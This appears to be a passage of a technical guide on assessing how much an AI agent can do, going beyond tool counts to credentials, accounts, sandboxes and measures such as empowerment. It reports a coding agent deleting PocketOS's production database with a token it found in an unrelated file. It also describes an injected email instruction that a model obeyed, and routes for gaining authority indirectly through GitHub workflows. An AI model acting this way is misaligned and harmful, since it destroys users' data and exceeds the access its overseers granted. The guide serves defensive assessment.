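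The labels' effect depended on their content, because a note of the same form about response times didn't reduce early use. The labels also separated the lower-privilege tools from the higher-privilege ones perfectly in every scenario, which real labels may not do.

Even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 39.3 percent of scenarios. An assessor should therefore count every write a broad tool allows, even if the agent also has a narrower tool and instructions to prefer it.

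## Joining tools to credentials, accounts and sandboxes

An assessor needs both the tool list, which shows the requests an agent can make, and the footprint, which shows the requests a service will accept with a given token. If the ticket assistant has only `search_tickets` and `get_ticket`, it can't change a ticket, even with a token that allows every Zendesk operation. If it has `reply_to_ticket` but a read-only token, Zendesk will refuse every reply.

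Often nobody has both the list of tools and the list of permission scopes. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the model that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. An administrator who knows a token's scopes may not know which tools use it.

### The overlap rule

Four things limit what an agent can do directly through a tool:

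- the operations that the tool's input can express, I(t)
- the operations that the token's grant F authorises, which is its footprint, A(F)
- the operations that the account behind the token may perform, U(t)
- the operations that the sandbox lets through, S(t)

The tool's direct reach is the overlap of these four sets:

E(t) = I(t) ∩ A(F) ∩ U(t) ∩ S(t)

This is the same set E that decides whether one tool subsumes another. The agent's direct reach is the union over all its tools:

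D = ⋃ E(t), over every tool t

If a tool can use several tokens, the assessor works out the overlap for each token and combines the results. A tool that edits local files usually needs no token, so the assessor leaves out the footprint and treats the operating-system user that runs the tool as the account.

Before combining the tools, the assessor has to find the actions that each tool and its credential, account and sandbox all allow. Suppose the ticket assistant has a shell with a read-only Zendesk token, a separate server runs `reply_to_ticket` with a token that allows everything, and the account and sandbox add no further limits.

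| Tool | Input can express | Token allows | Direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Read, reply, delete | Read | Read |
| `reply_to_ticket` | Reply | Read, reply, delete | Reply |

The assistant can read and reply. An assessor who pooled all the tools and all the tokens would find that at least one tool can request a deletion and at least one token allows it, and would wrongly conclude that the assistant can delete tickets. That conclusion becomes correct if the shell can read the other server's token.

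### The same scopes on two accounts

Since a GitHub scope can't exceed the user's own access, the `delete_repo` scope works only on repositories that the user administers.

Suppose a company with 40 private repositories gives the same coding agent to an intern and to the administrator of its GitHub organisation. Both agents have a shell with network access and a token with two scopes, `repo` and `delete_repo`. The intern can read ten repositories, change the code in two of them and administer none.

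| | Intern's agent | Administrator's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes | 2 | 2 |
| Repositories it can read | 10 | 40 |
| Repositories whose code it can change | 2 | 40 |
| Repositories it can delete | 0 | 40 |
| Can change team memberships | No | Yes |

The table includes the last row because `repo` also covers some of the organisation's resources, including team memberships. The two agents have the same tools, scopes and footprint, but the intern's agent can cause two of the table's four kinds of outcome and the administrator's can cause all four.

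If the company promotes the intern to administrator, the intern's agent gains the missing powers without any change to its tools or its token. The assessor should therefore record the account's role and check the agent again when the role changes.

A service can also restrict a token according to the app that uses it. GitHub lets an OAuth token with the `admin:org_hook` scope change only the organisation webhooks that the same app created.

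### A token for web domains that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took one request and nine seconds.

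The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. According to Crane's account in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it worked for Railway's whole API.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab agrees in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and describes three levels of token. An account token covers everything the user can access, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment. Railway also offers OAuth for outside apps. PocketOS had an account token, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

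Under the overlap rule, the deletion was possible because the agent could request it from the command line, the token allowed it, the account had access to the production volume, and the sandbox let the agent read the file and contact Railway. A project token limited to staging would probably have kept the agent away from production.

An assessor who listed only the credentials that PocketOS meant the agent to use would have missed this token. The assessor has to check everything the sandbox lets the agent read, including configuration files, source code and environment variables, and apply the rule to every credential found there. For each one, the assessor counts whatever actions the service accepts, regardless of the credential's intended purpose.

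Railway recovered the data and changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours. The delay makes a deletion easier to undo, but it doesn't narrow what an account token allows. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which leaves no tokens on disk, and writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. If PocketOS had connected the agent to that server but left the old token in its file, the agent could have sent the same request.

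### Payees and amounts

The overlap rule is only as precise as the operations in it, and a scope for bank transfers doesn't limit the payee or the amount. *Beyond OAuth* argues that finer scopes wouldn't solve this. A bank that wanted a separate scope for each combination of 200 payees and 50 amount ranges would need 10,000 scopes. Even these couldn't express an instruction such as "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

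The paper proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's written task serves as the authorisation. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to Citi and Chase.
2. Each bank uses a language model to turn the text into simple code, and then derives from the code the call it should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
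3. Citi tells the agent that the balance is $1,200 and signs the figure, so that the agent can't alter it unnoticed.
4. Chase checks the signature and the condition, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi.

If the agent tries to send $301, or to send the money to someone else, Chase asks the user for approval.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing a payee or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and asked the user about them. With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without extra approval. The other 29 left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere, and they ran too once the researchers wrote the details into the task.

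The result is strong for tasks the user specifies in full, but people often delegate a job to avoid looking up the details. PAuth also requires every participating service to read the user's task and run a language model that translates it correctly.

If a service enforces PAuth, an assessor can add the operations that the task implies as a fifth set in the overlap. The agent can still go beyond this set if the user approves the extra requests. For other services, the assessor should list each operation with any limits on its arguments, such as "three approved suppliers, up to $500".

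### Access that outlasts the task

An agent's reach can change while it works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure how much unneeded access an agent has at each step of a task. If H is the set of permissions the agent holds at step t and N is the set it needs for that step, the total exposure is

Σ |H_t \ N_t|, over every step t

This adds one for each unneeded permission at each step. Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a message, and each step needs one permission.

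| How the agent gets its permissions | Unneeded at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, and kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each only for its own step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues also simulated 12 longer workflows. An agent with every permission in the relevant area had an average exposure of 117.33. The average was 26 when the agent received all the task's permissions at the start, and 13 when it received each one on first use and kept it. It was zero when each permission expired after its step, but only because the simulation specified in advance which permissions every step needed.

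Requesting permissions step by step therefore halved the exposure, but the agent still finished with an average of 5.5 permissions it no longer needed, the same as when it received them all at the start. GitHub lets an app ask users to approve more scopes as it needs them. Such an app can end up with as much access as one that requested everything at once, unless someone removes the old scopes.

This is compatible with Xu's simulation, in which agents that requested narrow scopes step by step rarely ended with too much access. Xu compared the final grant with the needs of the whole workflow, while Yu and colleagues compared it with the needs of each step.

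Permissions that an agent keeps after it needs them give an attacker more to exploit. In a small test, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model, read, draft, send and archive email in a simulated mailbox. After the agent had sent the approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing a false instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with the false instruction. The message went out in the nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and the system blocked it in the three where the permission had expired. The test covers only one model and one workflow, so it shows that expiry can stop such an attack but not how often it would.

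The assessor should report the most access the agent has at any point during a task and any access it keeps afterwards. A token that works for a year counts in full, even if the agent needed it for only ten minutes.

### What an agent can do through other programs

Direct reach leaves out anything an agent can get another program to do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs, as long as the system's rules allow the interactions.

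In their example, Alice has permission to read a file of passwords and Bob doesn't. If Alice is also allowed to send messages to Bob and sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it, although his permissions haven't changed. His authority depends on both Alice's permissions and what she does with them.

Miller and Shapiro also compare two ways to copy a file on a Unix system. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names. `cp` has to be able to use all the user's files so that it can open whichever ones the user names. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files itself and passes them to `cat`, which needs no access to any others. Similarly, an agent's tool that accepts any file name needs much more authority than one that receives a file the user has already chosen.

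An agent can have indirect authority through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which runs jobs that developers describe in workflow files. A token with the `workflow` scope can add or change these files. GitHub warns that the files can expose a second token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which may have different scopes. Suppose an agent's own token has the `workflow` scope but can't publish software packages, and `GITHUB_TOKEN` can. The agent could add a workflow that publishes a package, and GitHub would run it, so publishing is within the agent's authority even though it is outside its footprint.

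Leaving out the `workflow` scope doesn't close this route completely. GitHub still accepts a workflow file without it if a file with the same path and contents exists on another branch of the repository. An agent could therefore copy an existing workflow to a new branch, though it couldn't write a new one. GitHub also warns that codespaces, its online development environments, can expose a `GITHUB_TOKEN` with different scopes.

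### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program an assessor might use can determine, for every system, whether the system's permissions and rules could ever let an agent obtain a particular right.

A table can represent permissions, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as read or write. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't contain it before.

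The proof uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. Harrison and colleagues show how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine, with rights in the table representing the machine's memory and current state. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary permission system will leak a right. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors elsewhere in the paper but upheld this result.

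The result doesn't prevent anyone from answering the question for a particular system. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file and nobody has the right to read it. Only one command grants that right, and only someone who already has the right can use it, so nobody can ever use the command and the right can't leak. An assessor can reason about real permissions the same way, by finding every operation that grants a right and checking whether anyone could meet its conditions.

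General methods also exist for restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if nobody can create new users or files, but the calculation may take too long to be useful. Other designs are much easier to analyse. In 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. For the Graham-Denning scheme, another well-known design, Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

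For a real agent, a cautious estimate is usually enough. Miller and Shapiro note that such an estimate can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The assessor can get one by drawing a map:

1. Mark the agent and every other agent, account and automated job in the system.
2. Draw an arrow from X to Y if X can write something that Y reads or runs, send Y instructions, or use Y's credentials. If X can change Y's permissions, add the rights it could grant to Y's powers.
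3. Follow the arrows from the agent. Record the powers of everything they lead to as "maybe", and everything else as "no".
4. Remove an arrow only after checking that something reliably blocks that route.

Suppose the ticket assistant can add notes to tickets, and a billing agent reads the notes and can issue refunds. The assistant has no refund tool, but its notes might lead the billing agent to issue a refund, so the assessor marks refunds as "maybe". If a person must approve each refund, the assessor can record that condition beside the entry. If the map is complete and no arrow leads to the payroll system, the assistant can't change salaries.

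*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies a similar method to groups of agents. Parisel points out that an agent may be able to approve access for others even if it doesn't have that access itself, which an ordinary review of its permissions could miss. His map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads. If two agents can communicate directly, he assumes that each can influence the other, because even a reply to a delegated task could contain instructions.

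Parisel then keeps only the arrows whose potential impact reaches a threshold that the organisation chooses. This makes a large map easier to review, but a path made of low-scoring arrows could disappear. An assessor who wants to reliably rule out a path should set the threshold to zero, which keeps every arrow.

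## Choosing a better figure and working one assessment through

The overlap rule gives an assessor the set of operations an agent can reach directly. That set may have hundreds of members, too many for an approval form, so the assessor still needs a short figure to report. Four measures could replace the tool count: the number of effect classes the agent reaches; the number of operations, with writes shown separately; the logarithm of the number of requests a policy permits; and empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions can determine what happens later.

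### Counting effect classes

The assessor writes a fixed list of kinds of outcome, such as reading a file or sending a message, and counts those that the agent can bring about. If D is the agent's direct reach and c(o) is the class of operation o, the figure is

K = |{c(o) : o ∈ D}|

A person who has the tool list and knows roughly what the credentials allow can probably do this in an hour.

The classes have to describe outcomes rather than tools. In Rombaut's study of coding agents, only Moatless Tools has dedicated tools for validating code, while the others run their tests through general commands. Counting categories of tools would give Moatless Tools an extra point for something the other agents can also do.

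The list also has to be detailed enough to distinguish one agent from another. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) used a list of 599 outcomes in 46 categories, including deleting a file outside the agent's workspace and reading a credentials file. They inspected the source code of three coding agents and ran experiments with synthetic data to find how many of the outcomes each configuration could produce.

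| Configuration | Outcomes reached | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, full access | 599 | 100% |
| Codex, with approvals | 597 | 99.7% |
| Gemini CLI, ordinary modes | 552 | 92.2% |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 89.6% |
| OpenCode, Plan mode | 537 | 89.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Plan mode | 76 | 12.7% |

OpenCode and Gemini CLI each have a Plan mode, meant for planning work before doing it. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves the shell, so the agent can still produce all 537 outcomes. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the figure falls by 86 percent. A good measure should fall when an agent loses a real power, but not when it loses a redundant tool.

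The count also hardly separates configurations that have a shell, which all score between 537 and 599 out of 599 outcomes. Each outcome counts equally, and a different list would give different shares. The figures are lower bounds, because Chen and colleagues may have missed a way to produce some outcome.

The figure doesn't reflect approvals either. In Codex's approval modes, a user or a reviewing model must agree to 279 of the 597 outcomes, whereas with full access the agent can produce all 599 alone. Gemini CLI reaches 552 outcomes in each of its ordinary modes, but the number that need the user's confirmation ranges from 473 in the default mode to seven in the most permissive one. An assessor should report how many outcomes need approval alongside the figure for breadth.

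Sorting outcomes into classes takes some judgement. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, sorted tools into three risk levels, and their two annotators disagreed about cases such as whether `create_draft` was low or medium risk. They settled disagreements by taking the higher level. Their main figure counts the visible tools at the medium and high levels. This leaves out harmless tools, but splitting `send_email` into two tools would still raise the count.

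### Counting operations, with writes apart

The number of operations is a finer measure. The footprint gives the number that the credentials authorise, |A(F)|, and the overlap rule reduces it to the number the agent can reach. If W is the set of all state-changing operations, the assessor reports two numbers:

(|D|, |D ∩ W|)

An agent that can reach 60 operations, 25 of which write data, scores (60, 25). The assessor needs the provider's table of scopes and methods, the tool list, the account's role and the sandbox settings. If the provider publishes such a table, a script can do most of the counting.

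Xu also recommends reporting the other two measures from the comparison of grants, services and administrative powers. Counting services can reverse a ranking. An agent that only has to list account summaries in Google Analytics could use `analytics.readonly`, which covers 73 methods in three services, or `analytics.edit`, which covers 148 methods in two. Writes and services gave opposite rankings for 31 of the 150 pairs of competing Google grants, more than any other two of Xu's measures.

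Four numbers are harder to compare than one, but the same grant is often smallest on all of them. This was true in 63.3 percent of the 588 decisions in which Xu showed models only the names of competing grants. Counting operations and writes is probably enough for an agent that uses a single service, but the number of services is worth adding when it works across several.

### The logarithm of permitted requests

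A count of operations doesn't show how many files or records an operation can touch. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, count whole requests instead. A request combines the person or program asking, the action, the resource and any conditions, such as a user ID. A policy P permits a request if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. The numbers are enormous, so Eiers and colleagues report most of them as logarithms:

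B(P) = log₂ |Allow(P)|

One extra unit means twice as many permitted requests.

Their program translates a policy into a logical formula whose solutions are the permitted requests, and a solver counts the solutions without listing them. In one test, an ordinary solver that listed solutions found 3,446 in 20 minutes, while their program counted about 130,000 in under a second. They released it as *Quacky*, which handles Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud policies. The assessor has to supply the full policy and a limit on the length of names, and the program also needs information on which actions apply to which types of resource.

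A simplified version of the permissions in a data breach at the bank Capital One shows what the method adds. The policy allowed its holder to list the contents of storage buckets and fetch files from them. Eiers and colleagues compare it with two policies that allow the same two actions, one limited to a bucket called `firewall` and the other to two files. The table shows the logarithm of the number of file names that each policy lets the holder fetch. Eiers and colleagues assumed names of up to 20 characters, drawn from a set of 66, and the last column repeats the calculation for names of up to 40 characters.

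| Files the policy covers | Up to 20 characters | Up to 40 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Any file | 120.9 | 241.8 |
| Any file in `firewall` | 66.5 | 187.4 |
| Two named files | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The measure distinguishes three policies that an operation count would treat as equal. But the figure for "any file" doubles when the assessor allows longer names, even though nobody has gained access. The gap between "any file" and one bucket stays at 54.4, so comparing two policies under the same limit is safer than quoting a single figure.

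Even the gap depends on the length of the bucket's name, which is irrelevant to what the agent can do. Each character in the name leaves one fewer for the rest of the path, which lowers the figure by about six. If the company renamed `firewall` to `logs`, the policy for that bucket would score about 24 higher.

Eiers and colleagues note that an assessor who knows which resources exist can count only those. Suppose the company has 5,000 files, of which 200 are in `firewall`. The three figures become 12.3, 7.6 and 1.0, but the plain numbers 5,000, 200 and 2 are now easier to read than these logarithms.

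The logarithm can also hide an important change. In December 2021, Amazon updated a policy for its automated support systems and accidentally included `s3:GetObject`, which fetches the contents of stored files. Amazon removed it after users noticed. In the simplified versions that Eiers and colleagues analysed, the faulty policy allows 47 actions and 2.22 × 10^205 requests, and the corrected one allows 46 actions and 1.78 × 10^205 requests, so `GetObject` accounts for about a fifth of all the requests. Removing a minor action, `s3:DescribeJob`, instead would also leave 46 actions, but the number of requests would still round to 2.22 × 10^205. The difference between the two actions is therefore clear from the request counts, but the logarithms of the counts for the faulty and corrected policies are 682.1 and 681.8, which both round to 682.

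Two of Microsoft's roles for virtual machines show a similar problem. The role that lets a person log in as an ordinary user scores 1,046.57, and the one that lets them log in as an administrator scores 1,047.57. The administrator role permits twice as many requests, but this doesn't reflect how much more an administrator can do after logging in.

The method works best for comparing two versions of a policy. The assessor counts the requests that the new version allows and the old one doesn't, and then the reverse. If both counts are above zero, each version allows something that the other forbids, which a single score wouldn't show. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same two-way comparison.

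### Empowerment

Empowerment comes from research on animals and robots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a general measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. They considered counting its possible actions, but pointed out that different actions don't always lead to different results. The same objection applies to counting an AI agent's tools.

They borrowed a quantity from the theory of communication. Mutual information, I(A; S), measures in bits how much the action A reveals about the later state S. If every action leads to the same state, it is zero. Empowerment over n steps is the highest mutual information the agent could achieve by choosing its sequences of actions in the best proportions:

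E = max I(Aⁿ; S), over all ways of choosing the n actions

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of actions and S is the state after the last action. If a given sequence always leads to the same final state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different final states the sequences can produce.

Suppose an agent has eight tools that all flip the same switch, and it can also do nothing. It takes one step, and the switch starts in the off position. There are nine choices but only two results, on and off. If the agent flips the switch with probability q, the mutual information is

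−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This is highest at q = ½, where it equals 1 bit. An agent that chose evenly among the nine options would flip the switch eight times out of nine and get only 0.50 bits, which is why the definition takes the maximum.

Suppose another agent has a single tool that can set a machine to any of 1,024 configurations. Its empowerment is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. It can produce 512 times as many results as the agent with eight tools.

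If the eight tools controlled eight separate switches, the agent could produce nine results in one step (3.17 bits) and 256 results in eight steps (8 bits), so the assessor has to state the number of steps. Empowerment also depends on reliability. If every attempt to flip the shared switch failed half the time, empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.32, although the agent could still produce both results.

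The definition of a state matters even more. Klyubin and colleagues define it by what the agent can perceive, because they wanted a measure that an animal or robot could use itself. By that definition, an agent that can open any one of 1,024 different files has 10 bits of empowerment without changing anything. Sending an email adds nothing if the agent can't perceive any effect. If an assessor instead defined the state as the condition of the company's systems, reads would add nothing and the figure would measure only the power to write. The assessor would also have to treat all comments as one result, because the text of a 20-character comment could otherwise add about 131 bits.

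Calculating exact empowerment also requires a model of how every sequence of actions changes the system. Building such a model is feasible for a switch or a small game, but hardly any assessor has one for a company's software. A later introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also called *Empowerment*, adds that the value depends on the current state of the world, so a full assessment would have to average over many starting points.

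### Estimating empowerment from an agent's behaviour

Without a complete model of the system, researchers can try to estimate empowerment from records of what an agent did. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built a program called EELMA for this purpose. It estimates "effective empowerment", which is the average mutual information between an agent's action and a state some random number of steps later, given the current state:

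E(π) = average of I(a; s′ | s)

The agent chooses its actions according to its own policy, π. The formula doesn't maximize over possible policies, so it measures the influence the agent exercises in practice.

EELMA turns the text of each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", get similar values. It then learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a set that includes random ones, once given only the current observation and once given the action as well. The average difference between its scores in the two cases estimates how much the action revealed about the future.

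Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on small grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, a game of moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. EELMA was also much more accurate on reworded descriptions than a method that counts each wording as a new state. On the reworded grid puzzles, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for the counting method.

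They then compared four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment also tended to perform better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, and the correlation across all the sites was only 0.39. In customer-service tasks for an airline, the estimate rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models to 0.74 for the largest. For a retailer, the order reversed because the smaller models made up many invalid tool calls, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

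Another test suggests that EELMA could help detect when an agent gains access. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows the size of the approximation error. Still, the estimate rose when the agent gained access to more of the site, even though nobody had specified in advance that logging in was important.

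A basic problem with using effective empowerment to measure breadth is that it depends on the model's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, the estimate for the grid puzzle fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the agent could still make the same moves.

The empowerment estimate may also reflect access that a task score misses. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the simulated Reddit site but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40 percent of its runs it left the test server and visited real websites. Song and colleagues treat this as an artificial boost to the empowerment score. For an assessor, though, open web access is part of what the agent can do and a good reason to check the sandbox.

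### How the four measures do on the tests

A figure for breadth should ignore repackaging and redundant tools, rise with new powers, and keep reads apart from writes.

| Measure | Repackaging | Redundant tool | New power | Reads and writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect classes | Passes | Passes | Passes only if the power opens a new class | Passes if the classes separate them |
| Operations and writes | Passes unless the provider splits or merges operations | Passes | Passes if the power is a new operation | Passes |
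| Logarithm of requests | Passes unless the provider splits or merges actions | Passes | Passes if the policy changes, but the rise may be tiny | Fails without a separate count for writes |
| Empowerment, exact | Passes | Passes | Passes if the result is a new state within the chosen number of steps | Fails, because one figure can't show both |

Policy analysis covers only what the credentials permit. If a developer adds a tool that uses a permission the agent already holds, the logarithm of requests stays the same even though the agent can do more. The operation count avoids this problem if the assessor uses the direct reach and not the footprint alone.

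### Three invented agents

The following agents and their figures are invented. The agents work for the same company, which uses an online office suite for files, messages, calendars and user accounts. Each agent acts for the same administrator, so the account doesn't restrict any of them further.

- Agent A writes a weekly activity report. It has 31 typed tools, each of which requests one operation, and eight narrow scopes that authorise exactly those 31 operations. Thirty of them read, and one posts the report as a message.
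- Agent B handles office administration with a single code runner. Its one scope authorises 240 operations, of which 150 write. The sandbox lets the code contact only the office suite and deletes all local files after each run.
- Agent C also handles office administration and has the same scope as B, but it works through 60 typed tools. Each requests one operation, and 25 of them write. A separate server runs the tools and keeps the token.

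The tool lists for A, B and C have 31, 1 and 60 lines, and none of the tools is redundant. A's tools and scopes match, so it reaches 31 operations. B's code can make any request to the office suite, so it reaches all 240 operations that its scope authorises. C's scope authorises the same 240 operations, but its tools can request only 60 of them.

The assessor could use 12 effect classes, one each for reading, changing and deleting each of the four kinds of item, with creating counted as changing. A can read all four and create messages, which makes five. C can read and change all four and delete calendar events, which makes nine. B covers all 12.

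The other two measures need simplifying assumptions. For requests, suppose every operation acts on any one of 1,000 items and takes no other argument. B then has 240 × 1,000 = 240,000 possible requests, and log₂ 240,000 = 17.9. For empowerment, suppose the agent takes one step, each write has one distinct result, and reads change nothing in the company's systems. B can then make any one of 150 changes or none, so its empowerment is log₂ 151 = 7.2 bits.

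| Measure | A | B | C | Order, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 31 | 1 | 60 | C, A, B |
| Scopes | 8 | 1 | 1 | A, then B and C tied |
| Effect classes, out of 12 | 5 | 12 | 9 | B, C, A |
| Operations | 31 | 240 | 60 | B, C, A |
| Writes | 1 | 150 | 25 | B, C, A |
| Logarithm of requests | 14.9 | 17.9 | 15.9 | B, C, A |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 | B, C, A |

A company that capped its agents at 40 tools would reject C and approve B, which has six times as many writes as C. If it instead capped them at five scopes, it would reject A, the only one of the three that can hardly change anything.

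The logarithm makes the agents look more alike than they are. B reaches nearly eight times as many operations as A, but its score is only 20 percent higher. An assessor who counted requests from the token alone would give C the same 17.9 as B.

B can do everything C can, since it has the same scope and its code can make any of C's requests. A and C are harder to compare. Suppose four of A's operations fetch sign-in records and C has no tool that can fetch them. C is larger by every measure except the scope count, but a reviewer who worries most about the privacy of those records would still prefer C.

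C's token also authorises 180 operations that its tools can't request, and 125 of them are write operations. A developer could add tools for any of the 180 without anyone approving a new scope. If the company gave C a shell that could read the server's token and contact the office suite, C would reach the same 240 operations as B. The assessor should therefore report both 60 and 240 for C.

### Which figure to use

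| Purpose | Figure | Effort | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting many agents for closer review | Effect classes | An hour or less per agent | A coarse list makes different agents look the same |
| Approving one agent's access | Operations and writes | Hours, or less with a published table | One operation may cover very different amounts of data |
| Checking a change to a cloud policy | Requests that only one version permits | Minutes with a working solver, more to set it up | The result depends on assumed name lengths |
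| Research in a test environment | Empowerment | Days or more | The result depends on the chosen states and steps, and estimates also depend on the model |

The times are rough guesses for someone who already has access to the agent and its documentation. For most approvals, operations and writes are the best choice. They need no special software, and a reviewer who doubts the total can check the operations one by one.

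A team could lower its operation count by placing its own server between the agent and the office suite and giving that server a single endpoint that accepts any instruction. Counting operations at the service that holds the data prevents this.

Reporting writes as a percentage is also risky. B's writes are 62.5 percent of its operations. If the company added 600 read operations, that share would fall to 17.9 percent, although B could still make all 150 kinds of change. The assessor should report the number of writes, not the percentage.

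Effect classes are easy to manipulate because someone has to write the list. A team that merged "change a file" and "delete a file" into one class would lower its agent's score. The company should use one list for all its agents and fix it before anyone applies for approval.

### A reporting line

A useful report lists the accounts and the sandbox as well as the counts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a list of the tools named in the prompt will miss access that comes from the agent's environment.

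The whole report fits in a few short phrases: the counting rule, the general-purpose tools, the operations, the writes, the accounts, the sandbox and the date. For the three invented agents, it could read:

- **Agent A:** 31 tools by the eight-step rule; no general-purpose tools; 31 operations, 1 write; one administrator account; no code execution; 5 December 2026.
- **Agent B:** 1 tool by the eight-step rule; 1 general-purpose tool (code runner); 240 operations, 150 writes; one administrator account; network access to the office suite only, local files deleted after each run; 5 December 2026.
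- **Agent C:** 60 tools by the eight-step rule; no general-purpose tools; 60 operations, 25 writes (token authorises 240 and 150); one administrator account; no code execution, separate server holds the token; 5 December 2026.

The tool count stays in the line because a reader can quickly check it against the live list. If a person has to approve some of the writes, the assessor can add how many, as in "25 writes, 10 with approval". If a provider doesn't publish which operations a scope covers, the assessor should give a minimum, such as "at least 60 operations", and say how they found those operations.

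## What a reported count predicts: selection errors, cost and risk

People often receive a count without the notes that should go with it, such as when a vendor advertises 452 tools or a colleague mentions that an agent has "only six permissions". Such a count is a poor guide to breadth, but it may still help predict how much the agent costs to run, how often it picks the wrong tool and how much harm it might do. The evidence is good for cost, mixed for selection errors and thin for harm.

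### Text the model has to read

Unless an application loads tools on demand, it sends the model every tool's description on every turn. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes a test set-up with 120 invented tools on six servers. The tools' descriptions take up about 47,300 tokens per turn, so over 20 turns the model would process about 946,000 tokens of descriptions. Providers may charge less for repeated text, but it still takes up room in the model's input.

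The number of tools only roughly predicts how many tokens their descriptions use. The 120 invented tools use about 394 tokens each, or about 47,000 in total, while the 218 tools in the smaller setting of *MCPVerse* use only about 44,000. According to *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), a tool description takes 200 to 800 tokens, so an agent with 50 tools could need anywhere from 10,000 to 40,000. Anyone given a tool count as evidence of token use should also ask for the number of tokens.

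Tool results also take up space, which a tool count doesn't reflect. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* covers 1,470 working MCP servers with distinct features, drawn from two public registries. Most had four or fewer tools, and the largest had 256. A language model tried calling the tools and succeeded with 1,312. The median response was 98 tokens, but one tool's responses averaged 557,766 tokens, almost four times the length of the descriptions of all 552 *MCPVerse* tools combined. The tests left out many popular services because they require a login.

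### Choosing the wrong tool

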